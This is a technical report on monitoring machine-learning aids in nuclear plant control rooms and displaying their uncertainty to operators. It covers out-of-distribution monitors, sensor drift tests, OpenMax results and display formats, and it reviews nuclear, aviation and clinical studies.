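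Suppose the diagnosis aid makes 20 errors in 200 held-back runs, and a list of two or more events counts as a warning. If the warning appears on 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 18 of the 180 right ones, answers with a warning are wrong 44% of the time and answers without one less than 4% of the time, a difference the crew can use. If it instead appears on 3 wrong answers and 27 right ones, the error rate is 10% with or without it. Showing the warning would then add work without helping the crew judge the answer, even if the method behind it performed well in a published benchmark.

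The 200 runs should include the first minutes of a disturbance, failed sensors and events that resemble each other, and the engineers should report results for each event as well as the average. They should also retrain the aid with one event left out, then test it on that event. Every answer will be wrong, because the aid can't name an event missing from its training. If most of those answers confidently list a single event, the display must not present a short list as a reason to trust the aid.

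Even a figure that passes is worth showing only if it changes what someone does in time to matter. A list of two possible events can prompt the crew to check the steam-line radiation reading before they choose a procedure. They would probably act the same at 82% as at 88%, so the screen doesn't need to show the difference. The feedwater controller may recalculate its uncertainty several times a second, far too fast for an operator to follow, so that figure belongs in an automatic monitor.

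## Detecting when an AI's output should not be relied on

An automatic monitor can check an AI component many times a second and signal when its output becomes doubtful. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes three kinds. An *environment monitor* checks whether the inputs are the kind the AI was built for, a *health monitor* looks inside the AI for signs of uncertainty, and a *behaviour monitor* checks the outputs against safe limits. Adelard, a safety consultancy owned by NCC Group, wrote the report under contract to the UK nuclear regulator, ONR. The published version, dated 4 March 2026, withholds the authors' names.

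A monitor can miss a bad output or reject a good one. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), on faults in industrial processes, defines a rate for each error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of unknown faults that the system classifies as known conditions, which could lead operators to a wrong decision. The *false rejection rate* is the share of known conditions that it classifies as unknown, which gives operators extra work. A detection rate is of little use without the false rejection rate, because a monitor that flagged every input would catch every unknown fault.

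### Checking the inputs

Many environment monitors start with a range check. If the level sensor reads −5%, or the reactor pressure is lower than in any training run, the monitor flags the input. Engineers can read and test every limit. The check matters for the diagnosis aid because diagnosis models are sensitive to false signals from faulty instruments (Cho and Lee, 2026, *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*).

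A range check looks at one reading at a time, so it misses combinations that make no sense together. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how readings normally vary together. For two readings it is:

D = √[(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here a and b are the distances of the two readings from their training averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Steam flow and feedwater flow rise and fall together in normal operation, and this example assumes a correlation of 0.95. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is 2.0. If steam flow is two above and feedwater flow is two below, as might happen when a feedwater pump fails, D is 12.6, although a range check would give the same result in both cases.

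This distance works best when the training data form a single cloud, but a diagnosis aid's data form a separate cluster for each event. Engineers can instead measure the distance to the nearest training examples:

S = (1 − e · eₖ) / 2

A network first turns the readings into a vector, e, scaled to length 1. The kth most similar training example has the vector eₖ. The dot product e · eₖ is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so S ranges from 0, for a close match, to 1.

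*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) tested this score on simulated nuclear accidents, with k set to 5. The network learned four types of event: loss of coolant, tube rupture, steam line break and feedwater line break. The author used conformal calibration on 142 further runs to set a threshold that should reject no more than 5% of known events, and the monitor rejected 3.8% of known test runs. Its detection of events absent from training varied much more.

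| Event absent from training | Runs flagged as unknown |
|---|---|
| Control rods withdrawn | About 100% |
| Control rods inserted | About 100% |
| Sudden loss of electrical load | About 100% |
| Break in the letdown line, which carries reactor water away for cleaning | About 100% |
| Moderator dilution, in which water without neutron-absorbing boron slowly enters the reactor | 8.8% |

The 8.8% is an average over five training runs from different random starts, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. That average and spread are only possible if one run caught about 44% of the dilutions and the other four caught almost none. The method and training events were the same in every run, so the result depended on the random start. The author attributes the misses to how slowly the readings change, which keeps most readings close to those of the known accidents.

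In a further test the author withheld each of the four known families in turn. The monitor flagged nearly all the runs of three of them, but only 36% of steam line breaks, whose readings resemble those of the remaining families. (The paper's conclusion also counts the letdown line break as hard to detect. In its results, that was true only of a rejected scoring method, which caught 13%.)

The monitor has two practical limits for control room use. It needs 30 readings at ten-second intervals before it can produce a result, so even the events it caught went unflagged for nearly five minutes. Lowering the false rejection rate also requires more calibration data. When the author aimed for 1% and added a safety margin, the 142 calibration runs were too few to support any finite threshold, so the monitor flagged nothing.

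An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its inputs into a few numbers and then rebuilds them, can also detect unfamiliar inputs. It learns to rebuild data like its training data well, so a large *reconstruction error*, the difference between the original and the rebuilt input, suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Yang and Kim (2019), in *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, used 40 simulated losses of coolant and 12 tube ruptures, and set the threshold at the largest error seen in training. They tested only one unknown run, a simulated steam line break. The error passed the threshold only in the later part of the run, after the accompanying diagnosis model had been switching between wrong answers.

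*Development of Diagnostic and Prognostic Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant* (Kim, 2022), a master's thesis from the same South Korean university, tested a more elaborate autoencoder on a larger set of disturbances. Kim trained it on 15 abnormal events, using 139 plant signals with noise added to imitate real instruments, and withheld five other events: a false high reading of the pressuriser level, a stopped charging pump, stopped feedwater pumps, an isolated steam line and a leaking steam generator tube. The autoencoder correctly sorted 96.72% of the test samples into known and unknown.

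That figure is less impressive than it looks because 84% of the samples came from known events, so a monitor that called every sample known would have scored 84%. Kim does not report separate error rates for known and unknown samples. If all the errors were missed unknowns, the monitor would have missed a fifth of the unknown samples. Tube leaks also made up 36 of the 49 unknown cases, and Kim had already used 115 of the 149 test cases to help set the thresholds.

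The training data must also cover ordinary operation. An autoencoder trained only on steady full-power data might flag a routine power increase. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* (2020) extends the approach to power increases, though its summary gives no detection rates.

### Sensor drift over weeks

A sensor that drifts by a tenth of a percentage point each week passes range checks for months and may never produce an input that looks unfamiliar. Adelard warns that AI is more susceptible than conventional software to gradual changes in its inputs, because it usually performs best on the kinds of data most common in training. Operators may also keep trusting the AI because it used to work well.

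The nuclear industry has an older method for finding such drift. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the usual US practice, in which technicians periodically isolate an instrument, sometimes remove it, and test it with known inputs. Online monitoring instead uses related sensors to predict what each sensor should read, then tracks the difference between the predicted and actual readings, called the *residual*. Technicians then need to visit only the sensors that seem to have drifted.

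Plants needed licence changes to use online monitoring in this way, so the NRC commissioned the University of Tennessee to write guidance for its reviewers, which became the three-volume NUREG/CR-6895. The first volume, Hines and Seibert's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006), surveys the methods, and the second, by Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008), covers the theory. Some of these methods learn the relationships between sensors from plant data, and Dennis counts the series among the NRC's earlier evaluations of machine learning that inform its requirements for AI.

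The precedent, online monitoring of sensors, addresses an easier problem than detecting when the diagnosis aid is wrong. When online monitoring flags a sensor, a technician can test it and see whether the monitor was right. After a few years the plant has a record of correct and false alarms. The plant will not build up such a record for the aid, because the accidents it diagnoses hardly ever happen.

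A *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is a common way to decide when residuals have shifted. It keeps a running sum, Λ, that starts at zero and changes with each new residual r:

Λ (new) = Λ (old) + (m / σ²) × (r − m/2)

Here m is the size of drift the engineers want to find and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals from a healthy sensor. The test signals drift when Λ rises to ln[(1 − β)/α]. When Λ falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], the test classifies the sensor as healthy and resets Λ to zero. The engineers choose the permitted chance of each error per decision, α for a false signal and β for missing a real drift.

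Suppose the test uses the daily average residual of a steam generator level sensor, with illustrative values of 1 percentage point for both σ and m, 1% for α and 10% for β. The upper limit is 4.5 and the lower limit is −2.3. A residual of 1 adds 0.5 to the sum, and a residual of 0 subtracts 0.5. The test would take about ten days to detect a constant error of 1 point. If the sensor drifts by 0.1 point a week, the sum tends to fall for the first five weeks, until the error passes 0.5.

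A healthy sensor would set off this test about once every two or three years with daily averages, but about every 15 minutes with a reading every second and the same settings. Readings a second apart also tend to share the same errors, whereas the formula assumes that each residual is independent of the last.

The method compares sensors with one another, so it can miss a group that drifts together, for example because the same technician adjusted all of them with a faulty reference instrument. It can also flag the wrong sensor if a drifting sensor's readings are used to predict those of other sensors.

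Engineers can apply the same test to the feedwater controller. If it predicts the water level a minute ahead, every minute yields a new residual, and a valve that responds more slowly each month will shift the average residual. Engineers cannot test the diagnosis aid this way during normal operation because there is no event to diagnose, so they can only test whether its inputs are drifting.

### Checking the AI's internal state

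Adelard lists several ways to obtain a confidence value from an AI component. Developers can train the AI to produce one, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. They can also check whether the models in an ensemble give different answers. If small changes in reactor pressure switch the diagnosis aid between tube rupture and coolant leak, or if its networks give different answers, a health monitor can flag the diagnosis.

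Adelard warns that any such value is "at best an approximation" and that nobody should treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. Calibrating the values on simulator runs does not remove this objection, because a real accident may not resemble those runs.

A health monitor also usually depends on the AI it is checking. For the unfamiliar leak that the aid displayed as "tube rupture, 91%", every network in an ensemble might give the same answer, even after small changes to the readings, and the monitor would then show the AI as healthy.

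*OpenMax* addresses this problem by adding an "untrained event" to the possible answers. It uses the z values that softmax turns into scores. For each known event, engineers average the z values over the training cases that the network classified correctly, then record how far the most extreme of those cases lie from the average. For a new input, the method calculates a weight ω between 0 and 1 for each event. The weight is close to 1 if the input lies farther from that event's average than nearly all its training cases did. The method then moves part of each z value to the untrained event:

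zₙ′ = (1 − ωₙ) zₙ  and  z₀′ = Σₙ ωₙ zₙ

Suppose, for illustration, that a network with three events produces z values of 6, 1 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the first event 99%. If the input is far from all three averages and every ω is 0.9, the first event's value falls to 0.6 and the untrained event's value is 6.3, so softmax gives the untrained event 99%.

In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) tested OpenMax at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute on a simulated 900-megawatt plant. They trained models on two of three accidents and tested whether OpenMax recognised the third as unknown. Each network used one of three common *activation functions*, the formulas that determine how its internal units respond.

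| Accident absent from training | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steam line break | 99% | 89% | 38% |

OpenMax reduced accuracy on known accidents by at most 1.43 percentage points. All nine networks had classified the known accidents perfectly beforehand, so ordinary testing would not have revealed that one of them would miss most steam line breaks.

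These are best-case figures, because Kim and colleagues chose the OpenMax setting that gave the highest average accuracy, and that average included the withheld accident. Developers could not tune the setting this way for a truly unknown event. The researchers suggest withholding a known event and tuning on that, but a setting that works for tube ruptures may not work for steam line breaks. The known accidents were also an easy test. The 2,511 five-minute samples came from only 81 simulator runs and overlapped heavily, and the researchers appear to have split individual samples, rather than whole runs, between training and testing.

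The steam line break was the hardest accident to recognise in this study and the hardest of the four known families withheld in the nearest-neighbour test. Two different algorithms had difficulty with it, which suggests that the problem is partly its resemblance to the other accidents. Yang and Kim's autoencoder was also slow to flag a steam line break, but they tested no other unknown event for comparison.

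### Checking the outputs

A behaviour monitor can work without diagnosing why the AI went wrong. For the feedwater controller, it could reject any valve command that is outside a permitted range or changes too fast. Adelard gives the example of interlocks on valve positions in a cooling system. These rules can run on simple conventional equipment, and engineers can test them thoroughly.

Checking only limits misses many errors. A valve held at 40% when it should be at 60% is still within the permitted range. The valve could also swing back and forth within its limits, and Adelard warns that an AI component's sensitivity to noise can cause this. The monitor can detect swinging by counting reversals, but it needs at least a rough estimate of the correct position to detect a valve held steady at the wrong one.

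A physics model can help show whether a measurement or the AI is wrong. The mass of water in a steam generator changes by feedwater flow minus steam flow, multiplied by time. As an illustration, if 500 kilograms of steam leave each second and 450 kilograms of feedwater enter, the steam generator loses 3 tonnes of water a minute. If the level reading stays constant, a flow or level measurement is probably wrong. If the level falls as predicted and the AI does not open the feedwater valve, the AI is probably wrong.

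During swell, the indicated level rises while the model predicts a fall, so a simple monitor would flag correct readings as errors. Engineers can account for bubbles in the model or widen the tolerance during power changes. Widening the tolerance is easier, but it makes the monitor less sensitive when the controller's task is hardest.

The conventional controller can also run in the background and calculate its own valve position. The monitor would then flag a difference of more than 10 percentage points that lasts 20 seconds (illustrative values). However, the AI is only worth having if it sometimes does something different and better, so a tighter limit on the difference reduces what the plant gains from it. Adelard describes the same trade-off for every limit on an AI's outputs.

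A frozen output needs its own test because even a good valve command barely changes at steady power, so a constant value does not prove a fault. A time stamp can show whether the computer is still producing results, but it can miss a frozen output because software can attach new time stamps to an old answer. Real sensor readings always contain some noise, so a command that stays identical to the last decimal place for several minutes is suspicious. A command that does not respond to a change in steam flow is stronger evidence that the output is frozen.

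Limits do little to catch errors by the diagnosis aid, since all eight of its possible answers are permitted. The monitor has to check whether the named event fits the plant. Kim's thesis does this with a separate autoencoder for each event. If the diagnosis model names a dropped control rod, the autoencoder trained on dropped rods reconstructs the current readings. If the reconstruction error is too large, the algorithm moves to the next most likely event. Kim reports 98.44% accuracy for this step. It can correct a diagnosis that confuses two known events, but the autoencoders were trained on the same simulator runs as the diagnosis model.

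A physical rule does not have that dependence. If the aid keeps diagnosing a tube rupture while the steam-line radiation reading stays flat for several minutes, the monitor can flag the contradiction. The rule cannot show whether the diagnosis is right in the first minute, before enough radioactive water has reached the detector, and a failed detector would make a correct diagnosis look wrong.

### When the monitor learned from the same data

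Adelard's main objection is to monitors that detect out-of-distribution inputs. Such a monitor has to learn from the training data what is familiar, so proving that it works involves many of the same difficulties as proving that the AI works. The methods also assume that the training data match what will arise in operation, and better detection may make the AI's answers less accurate. Adelard therefore advises that these monitors "should not be heavily relied upon". Developers should make the AI more robust and work out in the hazard analysis what would happen if an unfamiliar input went unnoticed.

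The nuclear studies support the advice, because detection ranged from nearly all runs to almost none, depending on the event, the activation function and the random start of training. But the objection applies more to errors in the training data than to gaps in it. If the training runs contain no dropped control rods, a distance measure can still flag one, because it only needs the readings to be unlike the training data. If every training run models a valve wrongly, the monitor learns the same mistake as the AI and may accept a wrong answer or flag readings from a healthy plant.

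One option is to give the monitor sensors that the AI does not use. If the steam-line radiation reading goes only to the monitor, a fault in that sensor cannot affect both. However, the AI will then make more mistakes because it loses one of its most useful inputs (Kim, Chae and Koo gave their models both containment and steam-side radiation). A compromise is to give both the reading and have the monitor apply a fixed rule to it. A sensor fault could still affect both, but the rule does not depend on the AI's training. Plants with several radiation detectors could do better by giving the monitor its own detector.

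Another reply is to use a simpler model to monitor the AI. Adelard points out that if a conventional system could always work out the right answer, the plant would install that system instead. This is a fair objection to replacing the diagnosis aid completely, but a monitor only has to detect a contradiction, as the radiation rule does, without diagnosing the event. For the feedwater controller, a conventional replacement already exists, which raises the question of why the plant needs the AI.

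Engineers can also narrow the conditions in which the AI may operate. The feedwater controller might run only between 30% and 100% power, with power changing by no more than 5% a minute and all level sensors agreeing to within 2 points (illustrative figures). A few lines of conventional logic can check these conditions without machine learning. The restriction has little downside because the conventional controller can take over outside them. This is the most convincing of the three replies for an AI that controls equipment, although it does not detect changes inside the permitted range, such as a replacement valve that responds more slowly.

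Restricting the conditions of use helps the diagnosis aid much less, because the aid exists for abnormal conditions and the crew cannot choose which ones occur. Its engineers could restrict it to disturbances that begin at full power, but some of those would still be missing from its training data.

### Matching monitors to failures

The table assumes that both components have all three kinds of monitor. Its last column lists the failures that none of them would catch.

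| Failure | Diagnosis aid | Feedwater controller | What no monitor would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | Environment monitor: range check and comparison with related sensors | Environment monitor, with the water balance as a second check | Several sensors failing together at plausible values that agree with one another |
| Unfamiliar event | Environment monitor: distance or reconstruction error. Health monitor, if the networks disagree | Behaviour monitor: the level departs from the prediction | An event whose readings closely resemble a known one, as some steam line breaks and most dilutions did in tests |
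| Slow drift | Environment monitor: sequential test on sensor residuals | The same test, and a behaviour monitor that follows errors in the predicted level | Related sensors drifting together, or a loss of diagnostic accuracy while no events occur |
| Frozen output | Behaviour monitor: old time stamp, or scores that ignore changing readings | Behaviour monitor: command identical for minutes, or no response to steam flow | A frozen diagnosis with new time stamps, until the readings change |
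| Confident error | Behaviour monitor: conflict with an independent reading, such as steam-line radiation | Behaviour monitor: output limits, water balance or a large difference from the conventional controller | A wrong diagnosis before any reading contradicts it, or a poor valve command within every limit |

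## Showing uncertainty on the operator's screen

Even when the diagnosis aid has a calibrated probability, a prediction set and working monitors, its engineers have to choose what to show a crew that may have less than a minute to read it. The right choice depends on what the crew has to decide.

### The decision comes first

In the first minutes of a disturbance, the crew can open the procedure for the event the aid names, check another reading first, or set the aid aside and work through the diagnostic steps in their own procedures. An uncertainty display is useful if it helps them choose among these options.

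The choice depends on costs as well as on probability. If a check takes c minutes and starting the wrong procedure wastes w minutes, checking saves time on average when

(1 − p) × w > c

where p is the probability that the aid is right. With an illustrative 1 minute for the check and 10 minutes for the wrong procedure, the crew should check whenever p is below 90%. At 62%, 75% or 88% they should therefore do the same thing, and what they need to know is which reading to check. The formula assumes that the check settles the question and that p is calibrated.

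The operator supervising the feedwater controller has to decide whether to leave it in control or prepare to take over. The probability that the valve is in the right position would be hard to use for this decision. The display would help more if it showed the likely range of the water level a minute from now and whether that range reaches the edge of the permitted band.

| Form | What it conveys | How operators may misread it | Task it suits |
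|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How likely one answer is | As more exact than it is, or as a measure of how serious the event is | Comparing a risk with a set threshold |
| Verbal grade, such as "low" | The rough level of confidence | Differently from person to person, and as a real jump where two grades meet | Deciding quickly whether to check |
| Interval around a trend | The likely range of future values | As a hard limit that the value cannot cross | Watching a level approach a limit |
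| Ranked list | The alternatives, in order | As one answer followed by clutter | Widening the search for a cause |
| Prediction set | The events that the aid cannot exclude at a chosen rate | As a complete list of what could be wrong | Choosing the next reading to check |
| Colour or blur | Where the uncertainty lies, at a glance | As an alarm colour, or as a faulty screen | Scanning a map or many values |
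| Abstention | That the AI has no answer it can support | As a sign that nothing is wrong | Cases where a wrong answer does more harm than none |

### Numbers, colours and words

How much a displayed probability can help depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes a display of the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. The researchers measured its benefit with the Brier skill score, the proportional reduction in the Brier score compared with having no tool. The most accurate version scored 0.41, but a version about as accurate as current weather forecasts scored only 0.07. People's probability estimates also remained less well calibrated than the tool's. The researchers recommend similar tests with pilots before anyone introduces such tools in cockpits.

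*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with colours as ways of showing an AI's uncertainty, in a study at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The 104 participants, about half of them students, played customer service staff at a company selling Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies and the participant chose one. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. The researchers told both groups that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

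| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the correct reply in the first email. In the second, the two yellow lights rated the replies equally and left the choice to the participant, whereas the numbers still ranked one above the other. This explanation is plausible, but two emails are too few to separate the effect of the display from the difficulty of the email. The groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain why. Reported workload did not differ significantly.

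If the explanation is right, where the colour thresholds are set matters more than whether the display uses colours or numbers. The diagnosis aid's illustrative outputs of 0.62 for tube rupture and 0.27 for a small coolant leak resemble the first email. The same thresholds would probably give the leak a red light, although the crew should still be considering it.

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a comparison of verbal and visual formats for showing uncertainty to intelligence analysts. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in wording, but they were inconsistent with every format. A display could also give a frequency, such as "right in 62 of 100 simulator runs like this one". Markus and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people understand frequencies better. In a nuclear plant, a frequency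 worded this way would also show the crew that the figure comes from a simulator.

### More answers or more numbers

Showing a second possible answer may help more than showing a confidence figure beside the first. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams*, asked 286 people recruited online to name the subjects of 24 photographs. One group worked alone. Four groups each saw either an image-recognition network's best answer or its best five, with or without bars showing its confidence. The last group saw the five answers in alphabetical order.

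Participants working alone gave the exact label for 25% of the photographs, compared with 46% to 50% in the groups with help. Much of this gain came from more exact wording, because participants working alone already named the right broad category 75% of the time. Participants given five answers were 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate than those given one, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the responses. The confidence bars made no significant difference to accuracy, but among participants given a single answer, those who saw a bar were less sure of themselves (66% confident on average, against 71%).

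The advantage of five answers is small, and direct comparisons between the individual groups with AI help showed no significant differences. Participants found the alphabetical list harder to use than the ranked one. A list could remind a nuclear crew of an event they had stopped considering, but it would not help them with wording, because they already know the names of the eight events.

### Confidence that changes during the event

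An operator who knows only an AI's overall reliability, such as "right in 90% of tests", cannot judge from that figure whether to believe the answer on the screen now. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested an alternative with pilots who used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated display of its confidence and how that had changed over time. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reports that the updated values led pilots to reconsider their decisions about icing and to decide more accurately than pilots who had only the overall figure.

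Of these experiments, the one on aircraft icing most closely resembles control room work, because professionals were dealing with a hazard as it developed. Unlike a tube rupture aid, however, an icing aid can learn from events that pilots meet fairly often.

People do not always rely less on an automated system when its displayed reliability falls. In the experiment in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants supervised a drone that searched for potholes automatically, and they could also inspect the road themselves. When simulated bad weather set in, an indicator showed a large fall in the drone's reliability. Participants with no other cue kept relying on the drone, although their own inspection would have been more accurate. Groups that also received a cue to reconsider were better at telling good results from bad, but their overall accuracy was not significantly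 higher.

The two results suggest that a designer should not rely on a crew busy with the plant to notice the diagnosis aid's confidence falling from 90% to 60%. If the fall should change what the crew does, the text of the advice should change too, and in some cases an alarm should sound.

### Forecasts, flags and silence

For the feedwater controller, an interval around a trend shows the uncertainty where the operator is already looking. For example, the water level might be 44% and the forecast for one minute ahead 41%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 45%. The whole interval lies inside the permitted band, which begins at 35%. If the forecast stays at 41% but the interval widens to between 32% and 50%, it extends below the band, and the operator has a reason to prepare to take over. The graph should also show the band's edge.

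*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a similar display for operators who supervise the loading of hydrogen fuel onto ships. The system estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators would see one map of the predicted concentration and another of the confidence in it. The system would also place the forecast in one of three zones: below the concentration at which hydrogen can burn, approaching it, or reaching it. A conventional shutdown system works independently of the AI.

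The three zones would not show how uncertain a forecast is. Hydrogen can burn in air at concentrations from 4%. In tests on recorded and simulated leaks, the complete system's forecasts were wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the 95% intervals were nearly 13 points wide. These averages include much higher concentrations, so the error near 4% may be smaller. But a forecast of 3% would still go into one of the lower zones, when the true concentration might already be above 4%.

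Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that operators may misinterpret uncertainty. They would ideally involve operators in developing the system, but otherwise propose training, or an extra layer that flags estimates from regions of high uncertainty as potentially unreliable. They advise operators to take precautions rather than wait when a forecast is uncertain. This makes sense for hydrogen, because ventilating a room or slowing the transfer does little harm if the forecast was wrong. The diagnosis aid has no equally safe default. A crew that isolated a healthy steam generator as a precaution would lose a means of cooling the reactor. A flag on the aid's diagnosis should therefore come with a specific action, such as checking a reading or returning to a given procedure step.

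Abstention goes further than a flag because it withholds the answer. It suits unfamiliar readings but is a poor choice for ambiguous ones, since the crew would lose the information that only two events remain likely.

The aid should also never leave its panel blank when it abstains. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on AI in nuclear safety reviews, describes how people treat silence from an automated system as evidence that nothing is wrong. The panel could instead display "No diagnosis: readings unlike training data. Use the diagnostic steps."

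### Two nuclear prototypes

Idaho National Laboratory has tried out a display of machine-learning confidence for plant maintenance. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a screen for one of the pumps that supply cooling water to a plant's condenser. A model classified the waterbox, the chamber through which this water enters or leaves the condenser, as healthy or fouled by debris. The screen showed this status with a confidence grade of low (50–70%), medium (71–90%) or high (above 90%). The percentage appeared only when the user hovered over the grade, because the designers thought people were poor at interpreting raw probabilities. The screen also ranked the measurements that had most influenced the model.

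Two participants each judged six cases, one for each combination of status and confidence, and chose whether to recommend maintenance or wait for more information. Between them, they made six decisions about a fouled waterbox. One participant recommended maintenance once, when the model's confidence was high, while the other chose to wait at every confidence level.

Both participants said they were surprised that the model used certain motor temperatures, which they did not consider useful for this diagnosis. Both wanted to see trends and to compare the expected motor current with the actual one. Agarwal and colleagues observed that the participants seemed to equate trusting the model with being able to verify it quickly. A study of two people cannot show whether a verbal grade works better than a percentage. It also cannot show that waiting was a mistake, because the researchers had no realistic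 way to judge whether a decision was correct. It does suggest that a better confidence label would have helped little without the trends the participants normally use to check a diagnosis.

Cho and Lee designed their screen for a control room. A button lights up when the AI detects an abnormal condition, and it opens a display that the operator reads from top to bottom and left to right. A yellow panel shows the most likely event and its procedure number. Other panels show the time left before a reactor trip, the parts of the plant that contributed most to the diagnosis, and whether each entry condition for the procedure is true. If the operator selects an item, its current values and trends appear on the same screen.

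This arrangement provides the trends that the Idaho participants wanted, and the entry conditions test the AI's answer against fixed rules. But Cho and Lee object to presenting a single confirmed diagnosis, and their display still shows one event first. The operator has to select that event to see the other candidates and their confidence levels, which a crew in a hurry may never do.

Two details could also mislead operators. The plant diagram shows in red the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, so an operator might think they have failed. Signal faults appear only when the software finds them, so an empty space could mean either that the signals are sound or that the check has stopped. Showing the time of the last check would remove the doubt. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the design with operators, but plan to do so by connecting it to a plant simulator.

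### Keeping advice apart from measurements

Some control room instruments are *qualified*, meaning tests or analysis have shown they will keep working through the heat, steam, radiation or shaking of an accident. The AI's output is not qualified, even when its inputs come from qualified sensors. If the AI's predictions and the instrument readings appear in the same typeface on the same panel, an operator may mistake a predicted value for a measured one.

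Operators may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two pressure sensors show a fall and the diagnosis aid reports a tube rupture. A crew might treat the diagnosis as a third independent indication, even though it is partly based on the two sensor readings. Stein recommends presenting AI findings as one source of evidence among several and making them less prominent than the evidence itself. In a control room, that could mean a separate panel with its own border and heading, which never covers an instrument reading or moves one to another page.

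Any measured value the crew uses to check the AI should come directly from the instrument, not through the AI's software. Otherwise, a fault that corrupts the AI's input could also corrupt the check.

The panel also needs to show when the diagnosis was calculated and when the readings behind it began. A diagnosis calculated at 14:07 may rest on readings that began at 14:02, before an operator started a pump. Without the start time of the readings, the crew cannot tell whether the diagnosis reflects the pump start. The panel should also name any sensor that the software has excluded as faulty, because the diagnosis then rests on less evidence than usual.

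### Reasons for and against

Designers often add explanations to help operators judge a model's answer, and these can work. The Idaho participants began to doubt the model after they saw which measurements it had used. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives a military example in which a model identifies a vehicle and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. An analyst who knows that the enemy paints several kinds of vehicle in that pattern can see that the answer may be wrong.

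Tomsett and colleagues also warn that an explanation may be meaningless when the input is unlike the training data. The explanation method still highlights some features, and the result can look as convincing as usual. They recommend showing explanations with an estimate of how unfamiliar the input is. They argue from examples and do not report an experiment.

In a randomised study that Stein describes, explanations did little to protect trained professionals from a model that was wrong. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

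One possible reason is that most explanations show only why the AI chose its answer. A crew that already leans towards tube rupture learns little from a list of readings that fit that diagnosis. The screen should also show which readings do not fit, and which would fit another event equally well. Dreslin and Baweja describe such an assistant, which marked cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing classifications. The experts who used it reviewed more of the contentious cases, although the effect on their accuracy depended on how relevant the arguments were.

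### Asking for the crew's view first

Once operators have seen the aid's answer, they may look mainly for evidence that supports it. A designer can try to prevent this by hiding the answer until the crew has recorded its own assessment. Markus and colleagues cite experiments in which interfaces that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance. However, these interfaces took more mental effort to use, and participants did not find them pleasant.

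Stein recommends the same order for nuclear safety reviews, but only for findings important enough to justify the extra effort. Those reviews can last months, while a crew may have only minutes to act. Recording a view first also doesn't fully protect people from being misled by automated advice. In the clinical studies that Stein cites, clinicians who had already given a correct answer changed it to a wrong one after such advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

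In an illustrative set of 100 disturbances, asking first prevents three wrong procedures that would each have wasted 10 minutes, but it takes the crew an extra minute every time, so they spend 100 minutes to save 30. If the aid asks only when its list has two or more events, then at the rates in the earlier example it would ask 16 times in 100 disturbances, and those requests would cover 70% of its wrong answers. The crew would then spend 16 minutes to save 21.

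Average time is an imperfect measure, because one ten-minute delay may do far more harm than ten one-minute delays. The selective version also does not prompt the crew when the AI is confident but wrong, which is when the crew most needs its own view.

A less demanding arrangement would fit a separate diagnosis into the checks that the crew already makes after a trip. The aid could withhold its answer during the first checks, and the senior operator could say aloud what the crew thinks has happened before opening the panel. Alternatively, one operator could diagnose the event from the instruments while another reads the aid. The separate diagnosis has to be somebody's assigned job, because having more people in the room is not enough protection on its own. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

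Giving the crew a minute to make its own assessment first is easier to justify in slower disturbances, such as a gradual leak with no trip. If the plant is only two or three minutes from a limit, the aid should show its answer at once.

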